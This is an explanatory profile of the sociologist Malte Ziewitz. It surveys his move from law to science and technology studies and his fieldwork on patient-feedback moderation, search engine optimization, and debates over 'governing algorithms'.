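# Malte Ziewitz: career, publications and research on algorithms and the people they score

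## How did Malte Ziewitz get from law in Hamburg to Cornell?

Malte Ziewitz is an ethnographer and sociologist of technology at Cornell University. Researchers read him mostly for asking what it means to say that algorithms "govern" people, and for his fieldwork among people who run rating and scoring systems, work around them or have to live with the scores. That fieldwork has covered patient feedback in British hospitals, search engine optimization, and ordinary people's attempts to repair bad credit scores, according to STS Infrastructures' *Malte Ziewitz Bio* (2021).

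His department belongs to science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how people make and use science and technology, and how both shape society and are shaped by it. In the interview *It's Important to Go to the Laboratory* (Ziewitz and Lynch, 2018), his Cornell colleague Michael Lynch gives much of the credit for the field to a unit at the University of Edinburgh. Scientists and administrators had set it up to broaden the education of science students, but its staff soon preferred to study science as a social activity, without first taking a view on how far scientific knowledge deserves its special standing.

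Ethnography means spending long periods with people and recording what they do and say in their own setting. For example, during his doctoral research at the University of California, Irvine, Lynch sat with a team on campus who were studying how the brain recovers from injury. He watched them assemble electron microscope images, choose among them and mark the features that interested them, because he wanted to see the handiwork that went into making the data a published paper would show.

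Strictly speaking, an algorithm is a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem, such as the procedure for long division. In public debate, people use the word for almost any automated system that sorts or decides, from search engines to credit scoring.

### Hamburg, Harvard and the fight over ICANN

Ziewitz started out in law. He passed the first of Germany's two state law examinations at the University of Hamburg in 2003, according to the author note in Mayer-Schönberger and Ziewitz (2007), *Jefferson Rebuffed*. That exam completes the university course and is roughly equivalent to a law degree elsewhere. Graduates who want to practise then train for about two years in courts, public offices and law firms before taking the second, which one German law teacher's *Short CV* at the University of Göttingen describes as the bar exam and the qualification for judicial office. Ziewitz's biographies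 list only the first exam. He also studied in Rome, according to a notice from the Oxford Internet Institute (2008), which gives neither a date nor a degree.

The Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) profile *Malte Ziewitz* dates his McCloy Fellowship to 2004. This is presumably the award that brings German graduates to Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, since he earned a Master in Public Administration at Harvard in 2006. In May of that year, the school issued Mayer-Schönberger and Ziewitz (2006), *Jefferson Rebuffed*, as a working paper, and a Columbia law review published it in 2007. His co-author, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, taught public policy at the school.

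It is about a failed negotiation at the United Nations World Summit on the Information Society, held in two phases, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, where governments quarrelled over ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers. ICANN managed the internet's few centralised functions. It set the policy for allocating blocks of numerical addresses, ran the root servers that let devices find one another, and decided which domain endings, such as .com or .info, could exist. It was a Californian non-profit corporation working under an agreement with the US Department of Commerce, and other governments resented the arrangement. In August 2005, for instance, ICANN postponed a decision on a .xxx ending for adult sites after the American government protested.

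On 30 September 2005, very late in the process, the European Union proposed a solution in less than a page and a half of text. ICANN would keep the daily running of names and numbers, and a new international body would set the policy. That body would have to respect "the architectural principles of the Internet", including openness and the end-to-end principle. Under the end-to-end principle, the network only carries packets of data from sender to recipient, without filtering, tracking or altering them, and the devices at the edges do everything else. The United States rejected the proposal almost at once.

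Mayer-Schönberger and Ziewitz call this a missed "constitutional moment", a phrase from the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman. They are referring to the ratification of the US Constitution, when reluctant states accepted a stronger central government on the understanding that amendments limiting its power, which became the Bill of Rights, would follow. The European plan offered a similar bargain of power in exchange for limits on its use, and it would have forced China to choose between an international body committed to openness and continued American control. The US rejection of the plan is puzzling, since the country's own Constitution was ratified through such a bargain.

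Bad timing and vague drafting account for some of it. Fear of losing power explains less than one might expect, they argue, because any open American pressure on ICANN already caused an outcry abroad, so Washington could hardly use the power it had. The lack of a court doesn't fully explain it either. The proposal gave internet users no rights they could enforce in court, which must have looked strange to American delegates. But a principle can bind a government without a lawsuit, and in a body that decides by consensus, any member could block a measure that broke the principles.

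They settle on political explanations. Law enforcement agencies wanted to be able to conduct surveillance, large telecom companies wanted to sell tiered internet service, and trademark owners and domain lawyers benefited from ICANN's rules. Nobody with comparable influence stood to gain from the European plan. The Bush administration also distrusted international institutions in general.

This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Mayer-Schönberger and Ziewitz infer what the Americans wanted from press reports, official letters and the interests of each industry. They can only report a rumour about whether the delegation had a mandate to negotiate so late. Consensus would also give the same veto to a government that dislikes openness.

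A footnote in the article raises a problem that seems deeper. The scheme assumes an "Internet community" whose shared beliefs could bind a world body. Mayer-Schönberger and Ziewitz find those beliefs in two technical memoranda that engineers drafted together, and they concede that nobody knows whether the memoranda still reflect the beliefs of about a billion users, more than a third of them in Asia. This was an aside in 2007, but six years later Ziewitz treated "the internet" and its "community" as the things to be explained.

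### Oxford

He joined the Oxford Internet Institute in October 2006 as one of its first doctoral students. In October 2008, when he was in his third year, PGP Corporation, a maker of encryption software, gave him its scholarship for 2008–09. The institute said his project was about how online reputation and rating systems govern human behaviour, and that he was interested in "new and innovative ways of achieving public policy goals". So he was still thinking about how to design policy, but now using something like a star rating instead of an international treaty.

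At some point he moved to Oxford's Institute for Science, Innovation and Society. An undated biography on an Austrian site, IMA's *Malte Ziewitz*, describes him as a doctoral candidate in STS there, working on the "practical politics" of review, rating and ranking schemes in healthcare and search engine optimization. His biographies give no date or reason for the move, which presumably happened between October 2008 and his doctorate in 2012. The author note in Ziewitz and Lynch lists the degree as a DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD) in management studies.

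He also continued to write about internet governance. He and Ian Brown wrote "A prehistory of internet governance", the opening chapter of an edited handbook that also has chapters on ICANN and internet addressing. Judging by its title, the chapter takes a different approach from *Jefferson Rebuffed*, beginning before the institutions that paper took as its starting point.

The break is clear in *In search of internet governance*, an article that grew out of a workshop at Oxford in March 2009. Ziewitz wrote it with Christian Pentzold, then at Chemnitz University of Technology, who studied how people cooperate through digital media. Ziewitz and Pentzold (2013) ask what each group of researchers does when it describes the field, rather than defining "internet governance" themselves. They observe that "governance" had come to mean almost anything and that the internet was turning up almost everywhere,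 so a search for the correct definition looked hopeless. (Later work often cites the article as 2014, the date of the printed issue.)

Ziewitz and Pentzold borrow two ideas for their argument. The sociologist John Law used "modes of ordering" for fairly regular patterns that an analyst can read into social life. A mode determines who counts as an actor, what causes what, and what the problem is. "Performativity" is the idea that a description helps bring about the thing it describes. Policy analysts already spoke of "frames", stories that pick out certain features of an issue and so suggest a remedy. The issue exists independently of the frame, whereas Ziewitz and Pentzold hold that a mode of ordering helps create the issue.

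Ziewitz and Pentzold demonstrate this with an English court case. In January 2010, Paul Chambers joked on Twitter that he would blow up an airport closed by snow if it did not reopen in time for his flight. An off-duty airport manager came across the message five days later. His superior classed it as a non-credible threat and passed it to the police, who arrested Chambers at work. A court fined him £1,000 for sending a message of "menacing character", but the High Court overturned the conviction in 2012. Ziewitz and Pentzold then retell the case five times, each time as a parody of one research tradition.

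| Research tradition | What the trial becomes | What ought to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Governance (with capitals) | A regulatory gap between global networks and national security | Governments, companies and civil society negotiate a new framework, ideally under the UN |
| Cyberlaw | A danger to an open platform | Twitter offers finer privacy controls, and perhaps citizens rate suspicious tweets |
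| Online self-governance | A clash between Twitter's own customs and English law | Officials study and strengthen the rules that users already follow |
| Governmentality and surveillance | A case of many scattered observers who together watch everyone | Researchers ask whether users will learn to police themselves |
| STS | A joke that turns into a threat as it passes from friends to airport to police | Researchers trace how each reading displaced the others |

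Ziewitz and Pentzold cite *Jefferson Rebuffed* in the top row. The parody there has a UN working group drawing up a "road map", which is close to what Ziewitz had earlier wanted for domain names. The cyberlaw parody describes a scheme in which citizens rate suspicious tweets. Ziewitz might have proposed something similar in 2008, when he was a doctoral student looking for innovative policy tools in rating systems.

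The STS version starts with a moody remark among friends, whereas the others start with a threat or a harmless joke. The tweet becomes a matter for airport security when a search turns it up, the police read it as possible evidence, and the prosecution holds its author responsible for the legal reading of his words. On this account, these steps and the people, forms and search tools involved in them produce the "menace". A researcher therefore has to follow the steps, which takes ethnography.

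Ziewitz and Pentzold wrote all the parodies themselves and acknowledge that parody simplifies and exaggerates, so the parodies cannot show that a working cyberlawyer would tell the story this way. They do make it hard to deny that the choice of a tradition decides much of the remedy in advance. The article gives no case of a study changing what a ministry or company did, which the bolder claim that research helps to create the world it describes would need. STS also has an advantage over the other traditions because, although it is parodied too, the concepts that organise the whole review come from STS writing. Ziewitz and Pentzold partly admit this when they grant that their article is another way of ordering the field.

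Ziewitz and Pentzold complain that most researchers of internet governance present their cases as neutral pictures of reality and say little about how they arrived at them. They recommend a closer empirical look at the activities hidden under the word "internet", which reads like a plan for the work Ziewitz was already doing. *Doing internet governance*, a later article in *Internet Policy Review*, cites them in support of its warning against treating institutions as given.

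### New York and Cornell

By the time the article came out, Ziewitz was a postdoctoral fellow in the Department of Media, Culture, and Communication at New York University. He worked there with Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher known for her writing on privacy, and with the Privacy Research Group, according to *Malte Ziewitz*, a profile from ISTC, a research centre at Irvine. The group belongs to the law school's Information Law Institute, which is why some of his biographies name the institute as a second affiliation. In New York he also helped to organise a 2013 conference on "governing algorithms".

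According to IAS, Cornell appointed him assistant professor in 2014 and associate professor in 2022. He received a National Science Foundation award in 2019. The department suited his interests well. Lynch recalls it as one of two American programmes that the foundation sponsored and that became flagships of the field.

Ziewitz kept questioning STS after he joined an STS department. In the 2018 interview, Lynch complains that the field is stuck in its own vocabulary and suggests, half seriously, blowing it up. Ziewitz answers in a short essay based on the philosopher Michel Serres's fable of the parasite, an uninvited guest who lives off a host and unsettles the household. He argues that STS began as such a guest among scientists who had expected something more helpful. He thinks it has since become a host, because it has its own core readings and job advertisements, and scholars "apply"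 its theories.

Lynch's remedy is to go back to the laboratory and look closely at what scientists do. Ziewitz takes this as advice more about the researcher than about science. In his view, fieldworkers should let the practices they study undermine the framework they arrived with, rather than fit those practices into it. His goal is "to expose one's own assumptions and put them up for grabs".

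## What did his fieldwork on online reviews and search engines find?

Ziewitz had been testing his assumptions against fieldwork since his doctorate. His Oxford thesis, *Evaluation as Governance* (2012), is about reviewing, rating and ranking on the web. It draws on a patient feedback site, where people write publicly about their hospital care, and on search engine optimization (SEO), in which consultants change their clients' websites to make the sites appear higher in search results.

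The title of the thesis claims that evaluating people is a way of governing them, which goes further than the usual view of a rating as a measurement. Once strangers can score a hotel in public, for instance, its manager has to answer to them and will probably run the place with the next review in mind, even though no rule requires it. In *Digitizing Valuation* (2022), an editorial in the journal *Valuation Studies*, Ziewitz and three colleagues cite the thesis on the question of "who or what becomes accountable to whom". They add that the people whom a scheme measures often have to account for themselves, while the people who construct the measure do not.

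One could say this about almost any rating site, but the fieldwork adds detail about who does the governing and how. In the healthcare case, much of the governing happened in a small office.

### In the moderation room

*How to attend to screens?* (Ziewitz, 2011) describes four months with a British social enterprise whose team of nine ran a patient feedback website. Patients, relatives, carers and staff sent in accounts of care in the National Health Service (NHS). The team published these "postings" and notified subscribing hospitals and NHS trusts (the public bodies that run hospitals and other services). The hope was that public feedback would give them a reason and an opportunity to improve. Ziewitz does not name the site, but later health researchers treat his work as a study of Care Opinion, formerly called Patient Opinion.

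He trained as a moderator, which meant editing postings before they appeared. He had expected to look for swearwords and spam. An experienced moderator, whom he calls Helen, spent two hours teaching him a good deal more:

- Take out the names of staff in negative postings, but leave them in positive ones.
- Add "I believe" or "in my opinion" where it isn't clear that a statement is the author's view.
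- Where a job title such as "the matron" would point to one person, write about a group of staff instead.
- Watch for details that would identify someone when a reader puts them together, such as the date and time of an appointment.
- Tone down anything that might count as defamation, because people might sue.
- Make sure the posting is more than a general political attack on the NHS.

A moderator also had to link the posting to the correct health service and edit the headline so that other patients would find it useful. Finally, the moderator scored the posting's "criticality" from 0 to 5, and more serious postings went to more senior people. Helen told Ziewitz to edit only when absolutely necessary, because the point was the patient's experience. He wrote in his notes that day that his head was spinning and his neck was stiff, but after another dozen hours of supervised practice he could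 navigate the system with some confidence.

These instructions conflict. Helen also told him that trusts were more likely to respond to "constructive" postings, so a moderator who wants the patient to get an answer has a reason to soften what the patient wrote. The rule about names protects individuals from public accusations they can't easily rebut, but it also means that postings on the site name nurses and doctors only to praise them and attribute bad care only to wards and departments.

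The criticality score perhaps best illustrates the thesis, because patients come to the site to judge a hospital and a moderator then judges what they wrote. Dimitra Petrakaki's *Tensions and Care in Moderation Work* (2018), a University of Sussex policy brief, examined the scoring more closely, using interviews with twelve Care Opinion employees in 2017. Only moderators and healthcare providers could see the score. Moderators disagreed about it, and in one case a senior moderator insisted on a three where a colleague had given a two. One interviewee said a story might praise the ambulance crew and the emergency department but condemn the trauma ward. The whole story still got one score, based on the worst part. Healthcare providers nevertheless tended to treat the scores as objective. Petrakaki proposed that people who post stories should also rate their own experience from 1 to 7.

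Petrakaki's interviews, conducted several years later, support Ziewitz's account of how much judgement moderation requires. She describes the work more warmly than the list of rules might suggest. Moderators alerted health services when an author seemed to be at risk, and they warned hospitals that a very critical story was coming so that staff could write a considered reply. Petrakaki calls this care work for authors, providers and colleagues, some of whom had subjects they could not face.

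### A parent's posting

One case from Ziewitz's time in the office shows why they might need it. A parent had written about a daughter who suffered from depression and had taken her own life some years earlier. The parent believed that severe communication problems at the trust had contributed to her death. A few days later, the trust sent a reply for publication. It acknowledged that a relative's death is distressing, pointed out that dissatisfied families could seek a third party's opinion, and added that the trust's figures for self-harm were below the national average. (Ziewitz and the team reworded both texts to protect the people involved.)

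The moderators were appalled. Helen repeated the sentence about third parties in disbelief, and Ziewitz found himself frowning and sighing along with the others. They also felt some sympathy for the trust, which was probably worried about the legal implications of saying anything in public. Two days later, another moderator, Liz, was getting upset again as she went through the options for dealing with the reply. Stuart, one of the directors, interrupted her, pointed at her screen and said that they had only the posting and did not know what had really happened.

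Within a few days, people had read the same few paragraphs as an expression of a parent's grief, as a legal risk for the trust and, in Stuart's case, as a document that nobody in the room could check. Each reading called for a different response. *Experience in action* (Ziewitz, 2017), an article in *Social Science & Medicine* that presumably draws on the same fieldwork, develops this idea by following a single posting from the moderation room back to its author and then into the hospital's wards and offices.

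Ziewitz argues that moderators, carers and clinical staff keep revising what a posting is about, whom it addresses and who the people in it are, and that in doing so they test versions of what happened. Health services, by contrast, speak of "capturing the patient experience", as if the experience were complete before anyone wrote it down. On Ziewitz's view, a posting is neither an accurate report nor an indisputable opinion. It becomes usable through a lot of work that visitors to the site never see, and public patient feedback would not be possible without it.

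This convincingly describes how the site operated, but what happened to a patient is not simply whatever the moderators and the hospital eventually settle on. Stuart's remark only makes sense if there was something to know about the daughter's treatment, and an inquiry with access to her records might have established some of it. Ziewitz's evidence concerns what people do without that access, as is normal on a feedback site.

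Four months of fieldwork in one office also can't show whether postings led to better care, or how often editing changed what a patient meant. Measuring the effect of editing would require comparing many submissions with their published versions. A researcher is also more likely to record a posting that causes an outcry in the office than polite ones about routine matters such as parking.

Ziewitz wrote his 2011 paper for a journal issue on screens, and he planned to use scenes from the office to show how screens matter in practice. His model was Annemarie Mol's ethnography of atherosclerosis in a Dutch town, which argued that surgeons, pathologists and doctors talking to patients each deal with a somewhat different disease because they do different things with it. Ziewitz tried to do the same for screens and failed. Whenever he had a good story about a screen, he noticed that he could replace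 the screen with a mouse, a chair or a sheet of paper and the story would barely change. He concluded that researchers help decide which objects stand out, even when they claim only to follow what people do. This applies to moderation too, although the editing rules and the criticality score are harder to dismiss as the researcher's choice, because the moderators themselves worked with them every day.

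### A feedback website for feedback websites

While he was still a doctoral student, Ziewitz and his collaborators also proposed How's My Feedback?, a project to let the public judge review sites. The Economic and Social Research Council, Britain's public funder of social science, supported it with a small grant. His biography at the Hans Bredow Institute lists him as principal investigator.

The group included people who designed, managed and used review schemes, as well as policy-makers, consumer representatives and academics. They met for two design workshops and a conference, and built a prototype website where users could publicly rate their experience with review and rating schemes, as they might rate a restaurant.

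Ziewitz organised the conference with Steve Woolgar, an STS scholar at Oxford, in cooperation with James Munro of Patient Opinion. It took place at Oxford's Saïd Business School on 28 June 2011. The programme, Oxford Martin School's *How's My Feedback?* (2011), lists speakers from several British universities and Copenhagen Business School. Participants were to discuss how to judge whether such schemes work, what kinds of governance they involve, and whether the project itself had succeeded as a piece of design. The organisers also asked what it means to evaluate the evaluators and whether "this business" would ever end.

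The worry is reasonable, because if public ratings are unfair or easy to distort, public ratings of rating sites are too. Somebody would have to moderate the new site, decide what counted as defamation of Yelp, and perhaps put up with being reviewed themselves. The organisers were evidently aware of this and wanted the people who run such schemes to experience these problems for themselves. Munro's involvement meant that someone from a working feedback site was helping to question the whole practice of public rating.

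The practical result seems to have been the prototype. In a short retrospective presentation for an STS conference in Denver, Ziewitz, Woolgar and Sugden (2015) describe the project as an experiment that let them consider what happens when evaluators have to evaluate their own activities, and how far provocation can take a researcher. They give no usage figures and name no review site that changed its practice as a result. They also ask how to "walk the fine line between sustaining and subverting a rationale of regulation", which the prototype could not show.

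How's My Feedback? looks like the kind of policy tool Ziewitz wanted in 2008, but its makers seem to have valued it mainly for the arguments it started.

### Good and bad optimization

Ziewitz did fieldwork with search engine optimization (SEO) consultants in the United Kingdom and published the results as *Rethinking Gaming* in *Social Studies of Science* in 2019. The consultants' income depends on a ranking that a company runs largely by software, whereas the parent who wrote to the feedback site was dealing with a team of people who could read the posting and argue about it.

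The best-known case in the article involves the American retailer JC Penney. Kozlowska (2021) explains in *Rethinking Gaming*, a summary of Ziewitz's article, that many irrelevant pages linked to the retailer's website. Google's software treats links as a sign that a page is relevant, so JC Penney rose in the unpaid results just before the holiday shopping season. *The New York Times* exposed the scheme in 2011. Google then pushed the company's pages far down the results, which reduced the number of visitors.

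Ziewitz thinks the phrase "gaming the system", which most people would apply to JC Penney, misdescribes the position of nearly everyone whom a ranking affects. The phrase implies that the rules are settled and that only cheats try to influence the system. A measure is supposedly most useful when it shows people and things as they usually are, but a business would be foolish to ignore a measure that matters. It may disappear from view if it does nothing, and the operator may penalise it for manipulation if it does too much, so it has to work out how much adjustment is acceptable.

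Google allows optimization but publishes guidelines on good and bad techniques, both to keep the results fair and to protect its business. This is difficult for consultants because the boundary between the two moves, and much of their work falls near it. Kozlowska gives the example of links. Is it acceptable to trade them with another site, but not to pay for them? Does it matter whether the client is a struggling small business or a large retailer?

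Consultants can't settle such questions by conscience alone, because Google's view has consequences for their clients. They can't simply follow instructions either, because the instructions don't cover every case. In Ziewitz's account, the search engine's operators create this moral ambiguity and leave the people they rank to deal with it. He calls the consultants' response "ethical work". They have to decide which techniques they can defend and act so that they can pass as ethical practitioners. For Ziewitz, being ethical in this sense is a practical skill that doesn't depend on finding out what a general moral principle requires.

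This also makes ethics part of how Google governs. Google can't list every forbidden technique, so it relies a good deal on consultants restraining themselves because they are unsure what it allows. Consultants can also dispute Google's judgement, so Ziewitz treats the meaning of "good" optimization as a struggle over authority. Consultants have to justify their methods to Google far more than Google has to justify its rankings to them, and this question of who answers to whom runs through his thesis.

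Google may need to leave its guidelines somewhat vague to keep search results useful, because spammers could learn from a complete and precise list of forbidden techniques what they could still get away with. And although some cases are doubtful, thousands of irrelevant links pointing to a department store are hard to defend on any reading of the guidelines. Ziewitz's argument is strongest for the ordinary consultant who is trying to comply, and weaker as a reason to give up the word "gaming" altogether.

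Kozlowska, a sociologist who worked on responsible AI at Microsoft, applies the argument to engineering. She suggests that developers of systems that rank or score people should ask how much ethical work they are imposing and on whom, how they will detect manipulation, and whether they can offer fair penalties and a way to appeal. Her recommendations go further than a study of search consultants alone can support. A person with a low credit score, for example, may have no consultant to turn to and little idea of what the operator would count as cheating.

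Like Ziewitz, Ivanova (2025) describes SEO specialists coping with uncertainty, but in *Algorithmic Labor As a Game* she treats it mainly as a problem of labour. In her account, Google's search engine is a privately owned marketplace where websites compete for attention, and businesses pay specialists to take responsibility for their visibility there. This suggests a less flattering reading of ethical work, as another task the platform leaves to others.

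Schultheiß and Lewandowski (2020), in *Outside the industry, nobody knows what we do*, interviewed 15 German search engine optimizers and content providers (content managers and online journalists). The interviewees considered SEO necessary for anyone who wants to be found, and the content providers had come to depend on the optimizers. This fits Ziewitz's objection to the idea that a few cheats tamper with an otherwise natural ranking, since little of the ranking may be natural if newsrooms routinely optimize.

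The German interviews record how people describe their work and what they think of it, whereas Ziewitz, as an ethnographer, could also see what they did when a client wanted results and a technique looked risky. Neither study measures how common bad optimization is, and the interviews don't directly test Ziewitz's claim that Google delegates moral ambiguity. But the interviewees also discussed search users, who have little place in his account. They believed that most users knew hardly anything about SEO and so could not realistically judge its influence on what they saw. If that is right, consultants and Google are negotiating over what counts as fair without the people whom unfair results would mislead. However, Schultheiß and Lewandowski did not interview users, so this is the industry's impression of them.

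## What did he argue about "governing algorithms"?

The search consultants in Ziewitz's fieldwork worked with software they could not inspect, and by 2013 many scholars and officials were describing much of public life in similar terms. On 16 and 17 May of that year, during his New York fellowship, Ziewitz organised a conference called "Governing Algorithms" at New York University (NYU) with Helen Nissenbaum, who directed the law school's Information Law Institute, and Solon Barocas and Sophie Hood, also of NYU.

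In the conference announcement, also titled *Governing Algorithms*, Ziewitz (2013) asked what algorithms "govern", and what role people give to "algorithms" when they claim that algorithms govern. The organisers seem to have chosen the title for its ambiguity. Musiani (2013), who attended, explains in *Governance by algorithms* that the title can refer to governments' attempts to regulate algorithms or to the power of algorithms over people.

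Robert Tarjan, a Princeton computer scientist, opened the first day with a talk on how his field sees algorithms, according to NYU Law's account of the conference. Claudia Perlich, chief data scientist at an advertising company, followed with stories from online advertising. The next day's main speakers came from communication, law, management and sociology. Hardt (2013), a computer scientist who blogged about the conference in *Occupy algorithms*, counted more than a dozen fields there. Hardt recalls spending about an hour learning what "socio-technical performativity of algorithms" meant and then forgetting it.

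The sharpest disagreement was on the finance panel. Frank Pasquale, a law professor, argued that financial firms used algorithms to justify arbitrary practices and evade regulation, and largely blamed secrecy for the failings of credit scores. Tal Zarsky, another law professor, disagreed. Hardt thought the industry's defence of secrecy was at least reasonable. He gave the example of the number of books in a family's home, which supposedly predicts how well a child will do at school. If a school used the number as an entrance test, parents would buy books and it would stop predicting anything, even though nobody had lied. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it for control. The law doesn't apply to sorting rocks, because rocks don't change in response to how they are classified.

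### The provocations

The main speakers were responding to a twelve-page discussion paper. In *Governing Algorithms: A Provocation Piece*, Barocas, Hood and Ziewitz (2013) collect some of the grander claims of the time, for instance that algorithms compete for our living rooms and have written symphonies as moving as Beethoven's. They then set out "to trouble the coherence of the algorithm as an analytical category", mostly by asking questions. Musiani relays several of them:

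- Who are the arbiters of algorithms?
- Does someone who designs an algorithm claim authority over more than the algorithm?
- How much autonomy do algorithms have, if any?
- Would regulating them be possible, and what effects would it have?
- What would it mean to resist them?

The question about resistance is hard to answer. A driver can ignore a navigation app, but a shop owner who objects to a search ranking can't easily opt out of it, and changing the shop's website to rise in the ranking is closer to cooperation than to resistance.

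In *The Cathedral of Computation*, an essay in *The Atlantic*, Bogost (2015) suggested replacing "algorithm" with "God" and asking whether the meaning changes, which is one way to find out what the word contributes to a claim. Ziewitz later cited the essay and observed that "algorithm" had replaced older words such as "technology" and "system".

The test works better with a less dramatic substitute. Replacing "Google's algorithm" with "Google" in "Google's algorithm pushed the retailer down the results" loses little and makes the subject a company that somebody can question. No such replacement makes sense in "this algorithm sorts a list in fewer steps than that one". Problems arise when people treat the first sentence as if it were as precise as the second.

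### A drama in two acts

Ziewitz developed these questions into an argument in *Governing Algorithms: Myth, Mess, and Methods* (2016), his introduction to a special issue of *Science, Technology, & Human Values* based on the conference. It begins at the end of the second day, when a young man at the microphone asks, "what actually is an algorithm?" Tarjan had given an opening talk on roughly this subject, so the young man presumably wanted more than the textbook definition and was asking what everyone had been talking about since.

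Ziewitz starts with what he calls the "algorithmic drama", a familiar story about algorithms. In the first act, algorithms appear as powerful actors. His example is a paragraph by the journalism researcher Nicholas Diakopoulos, in which algorithms "adjudicate" decisions in search, education, political campaigns and welfare, make mistakes and exercise power. Such long, mixed lists make algorithms seem relevant to almost everything. Algorithms also seem powerful because "algorithms" is repeatedly the subject of the sentence, where one might expect a company or an agency.

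In the second act, the algorithm turns out to be very hard to understand. Writers call it a black box and propose ways to open it, such as disclosing the code, reverse engineering it or auditing it. But readers also tend to see this obscurity as a further sign of its power, which leads back to the first act. Ziewitz concedes that the Diakopoulos paragraph could have opened his own special issue.

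He speculates that the story is so attractive because people talking about politics tend to prefer a single decision maker to a messier reality. "The algorithm" can fill that role, and the usual worries about power, secrecy and fairness then apply to it with little change. He compares the result to Adam Smith's "invisible hand", another memorable story about where order comes from.

This figure becomes harder to identify when researchers study it closely. Ziewitz discusses historians, sociologists and anthropologists who set out to study an algorithm and ended up writing about something larger, such as the material history of credit scoring or the infrastructure that lets automated accounts police Wikipedia. In a later review of the anthropology of algorithms, Schinkel jokes that the field's "expeditions seeking algorithms return empty-handed". Dourish, a computer scientist who spoke in the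 conference's closing session, later cited the formula "algorithms + data structures = programs" to ask what a focus on algorithms leaves out. By that formula, a newspaper that blames "the algorithm" for a program's behaviour omits the data.

Ziewitz concludes that algorithms are many diverse things, "and so there may not be a 'they' at all". This is more convincing as a warning against general claims about what "algorithms" do to society than as a claim that nothing exists to study, since hospitals are diverse too and a regulator can still inspect one.

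### Algorithms as sensitizing devices

Ziewitz advises against dropping the word "algorithm", even if the drama is misleading, because people use it constantly and a researcher who ignored it would miss an important part of the debate. He suggests treating algorithms as "sensitizing devices", adapting the sociologist Herbert Blumer's term "sensitizing concept". A sensitizing concept directs a researcher's attention and raises questions without fixing in advance what the researcher will find.

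Suppose a housing officer tells an applicant that "the algorithm" has put her at the bottom of the waiting list. A researcher who takes Ziewitz's advice would start with this statement rather than the code, and ask who makes it to whom, what they are trying to explain, and what they no longer have to explain after making it.

The essay applies this approach to agency, transparency and normativity (how things ought to be). On agency, Ziewitz wants researchers to trace how people, data and software together produce an effect, rather than assume that the software acted. On transparency, he questions the assumption that algorithms always hide things. He cites Fabian Muniesa's study of the Arizona Stock Exchange, which suggests that writing an algorithm can force its designers to spell out their theory of how a market should work. On normativity, he doubts that one can identify values just by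 reading the code. He cites the sociologists Anderson and Sharrock, who locate the objectivity of a judgement in practices that others can observe and review.

The other papers in the issue take different approaches. Lucas Introna writes about plagiarism software, Daniel Neyland about an "ethical" airport surveillance system, Kate Crawford about conflict in the publics that algorithms bring together, Mike Ananny about the ethics of networked information, and Zarsky about efficiency and fairness in credit scoring.

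A simplified search ranking shows what is at stake for accountability. Suppose a search engine scores each page from 0 to 1 on how well its text matches the query and, separately, from 0 to 1 on its links from other sites. The page's total is 60% of its text score plus 40% of its link score.

| | Text mark | Link mark | Total at 60/40 | Total at 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plumber | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
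| Second plumber | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The second plumber comes first under the 60/40 formula and second under the 80/20 one. If the company published its code, the first plumber would learn that she lost the top place because of the weight on links, but not who chose 40%, what they were trying to achieve or whether anyone had objected. She also couldn't tell from the code whether her rival had earned the links or bought them. The engineer, the manager who approved the weights, the people who run the linking sites and perhaps a search consultant all contributed to the result. The formula doesn't show which of them owes her an explanation, because that depends on their duties.

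Real rankings are even harder to trace to anyone. Hardt reports from the panel on search that a list of results that seems neutral contains hundreds of design choices users never see.

One fairly simple reply is that a legislature could make the search company legally responsible for its results, whichever employee chose the weights, as a manufacturer may be liable for a faulty kettle. The plumber would then have somebody to complain to, but she would still need a standard for what counts as a faulty ranking, which is harder to write than a standard for kettles.

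### A walk around Oxford

Ziewitz also tried following an algorithm himself. The reading list for the 2013 conference, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Governing Algorithms*, includes his 2011 working paper "How to think about an algorithm? Notes from a not quite random walk". The finished article, *A not quite random walk* (2017), appeared in *Big Data & Society*.

He and a companion walked around Oxford without a map or GPS. They made up an algorithm on the spot, a few simple rules for choosing which way to go at each junction, and followed it. He modelled the walk on the "tutorial cases" of Harold Garfinkel, the sociologist who founded ethnomethodology, the study of the everyday methods people use to make sense of what is going on. In a tutorial case, the researcher learns about an activity by doing it under conditions that make it strange.

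The rules did not cover what the walkers came across, so the walkers had to keep revising both the rules and their view of what they were seeing. In an invented example, someone told to "turn left at every second junction" reaches a private drive and has to decide whether it is a junction. No rule can settle all such questions, because a further rule about private drives would also need interpreting.

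Ziewitz also describes the "stickiness" of the procedure, which presumably means that the walkers kept following it even though they could have stopped at any time. The walkers invoked the algorithm selectively, treating it as a clear and definite thing on some occasions but not others.

The American Sociological Association's section on ethnomethodology and conversation analysis gave the article its best paper award. In the citation, ASA EMCA's *2020 EMCA Best Paper Award* (2020), the committee points out that apparently neutral rules created ethical dilemmas on the walk. The rules also removed both the need and the opportunity for the two men to discuss what each wanted. This may be the most useful observation for thinking about larger systems. A council that allocates housing by formula, for example, may avoid an argument about who deserves a home, and some of its members may prefer that.

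The committee praises Ziewitz for opening the black box and putting people inside, but he says he studies the algorithm as a figure people use to make sense of what they observe, not as a technical object. This difference affects how much the walk can prove. The walk shows that people must interpret the instructions they follow, for example when they reach a private drive. A computer applies whatever definition it has, even a bad one, without considering what the programmer meant.

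The comparison therefore works best for the people around a system, who write the definitions, handle the exceptions and decide when to blame the software. Even there it is limited, because the walkers could change their rules whenever they liked, while someone harmed by a credit score cannot change the rules behind it.

### People inside the machine

The anthropologist Nick Seaver approached the same drama by studying people who build algorithms. In *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?*, Seaver (2018) describes an engineer he calls Brad, who worked on automated playlists at a music recommendation company. Brad judged his algorithm by listening to its results. If they sounded good, he asked a teammate to try it, and then the whole team and their product manager did. The company then tested the new settings on its staff and on small groups of users before releasing them to everyone,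 and at any stage someone's dislike of a song could change the software.

Seaver objects to the drama partly because of the role it gives its critics. If algorithms are cold and inhuman, anthropologists get to defend whatever is warm and human, and have little reason to study people like Brad. He concludes that there are no algorithmic decisions, "only ways of seeing decisions as algorithmic".

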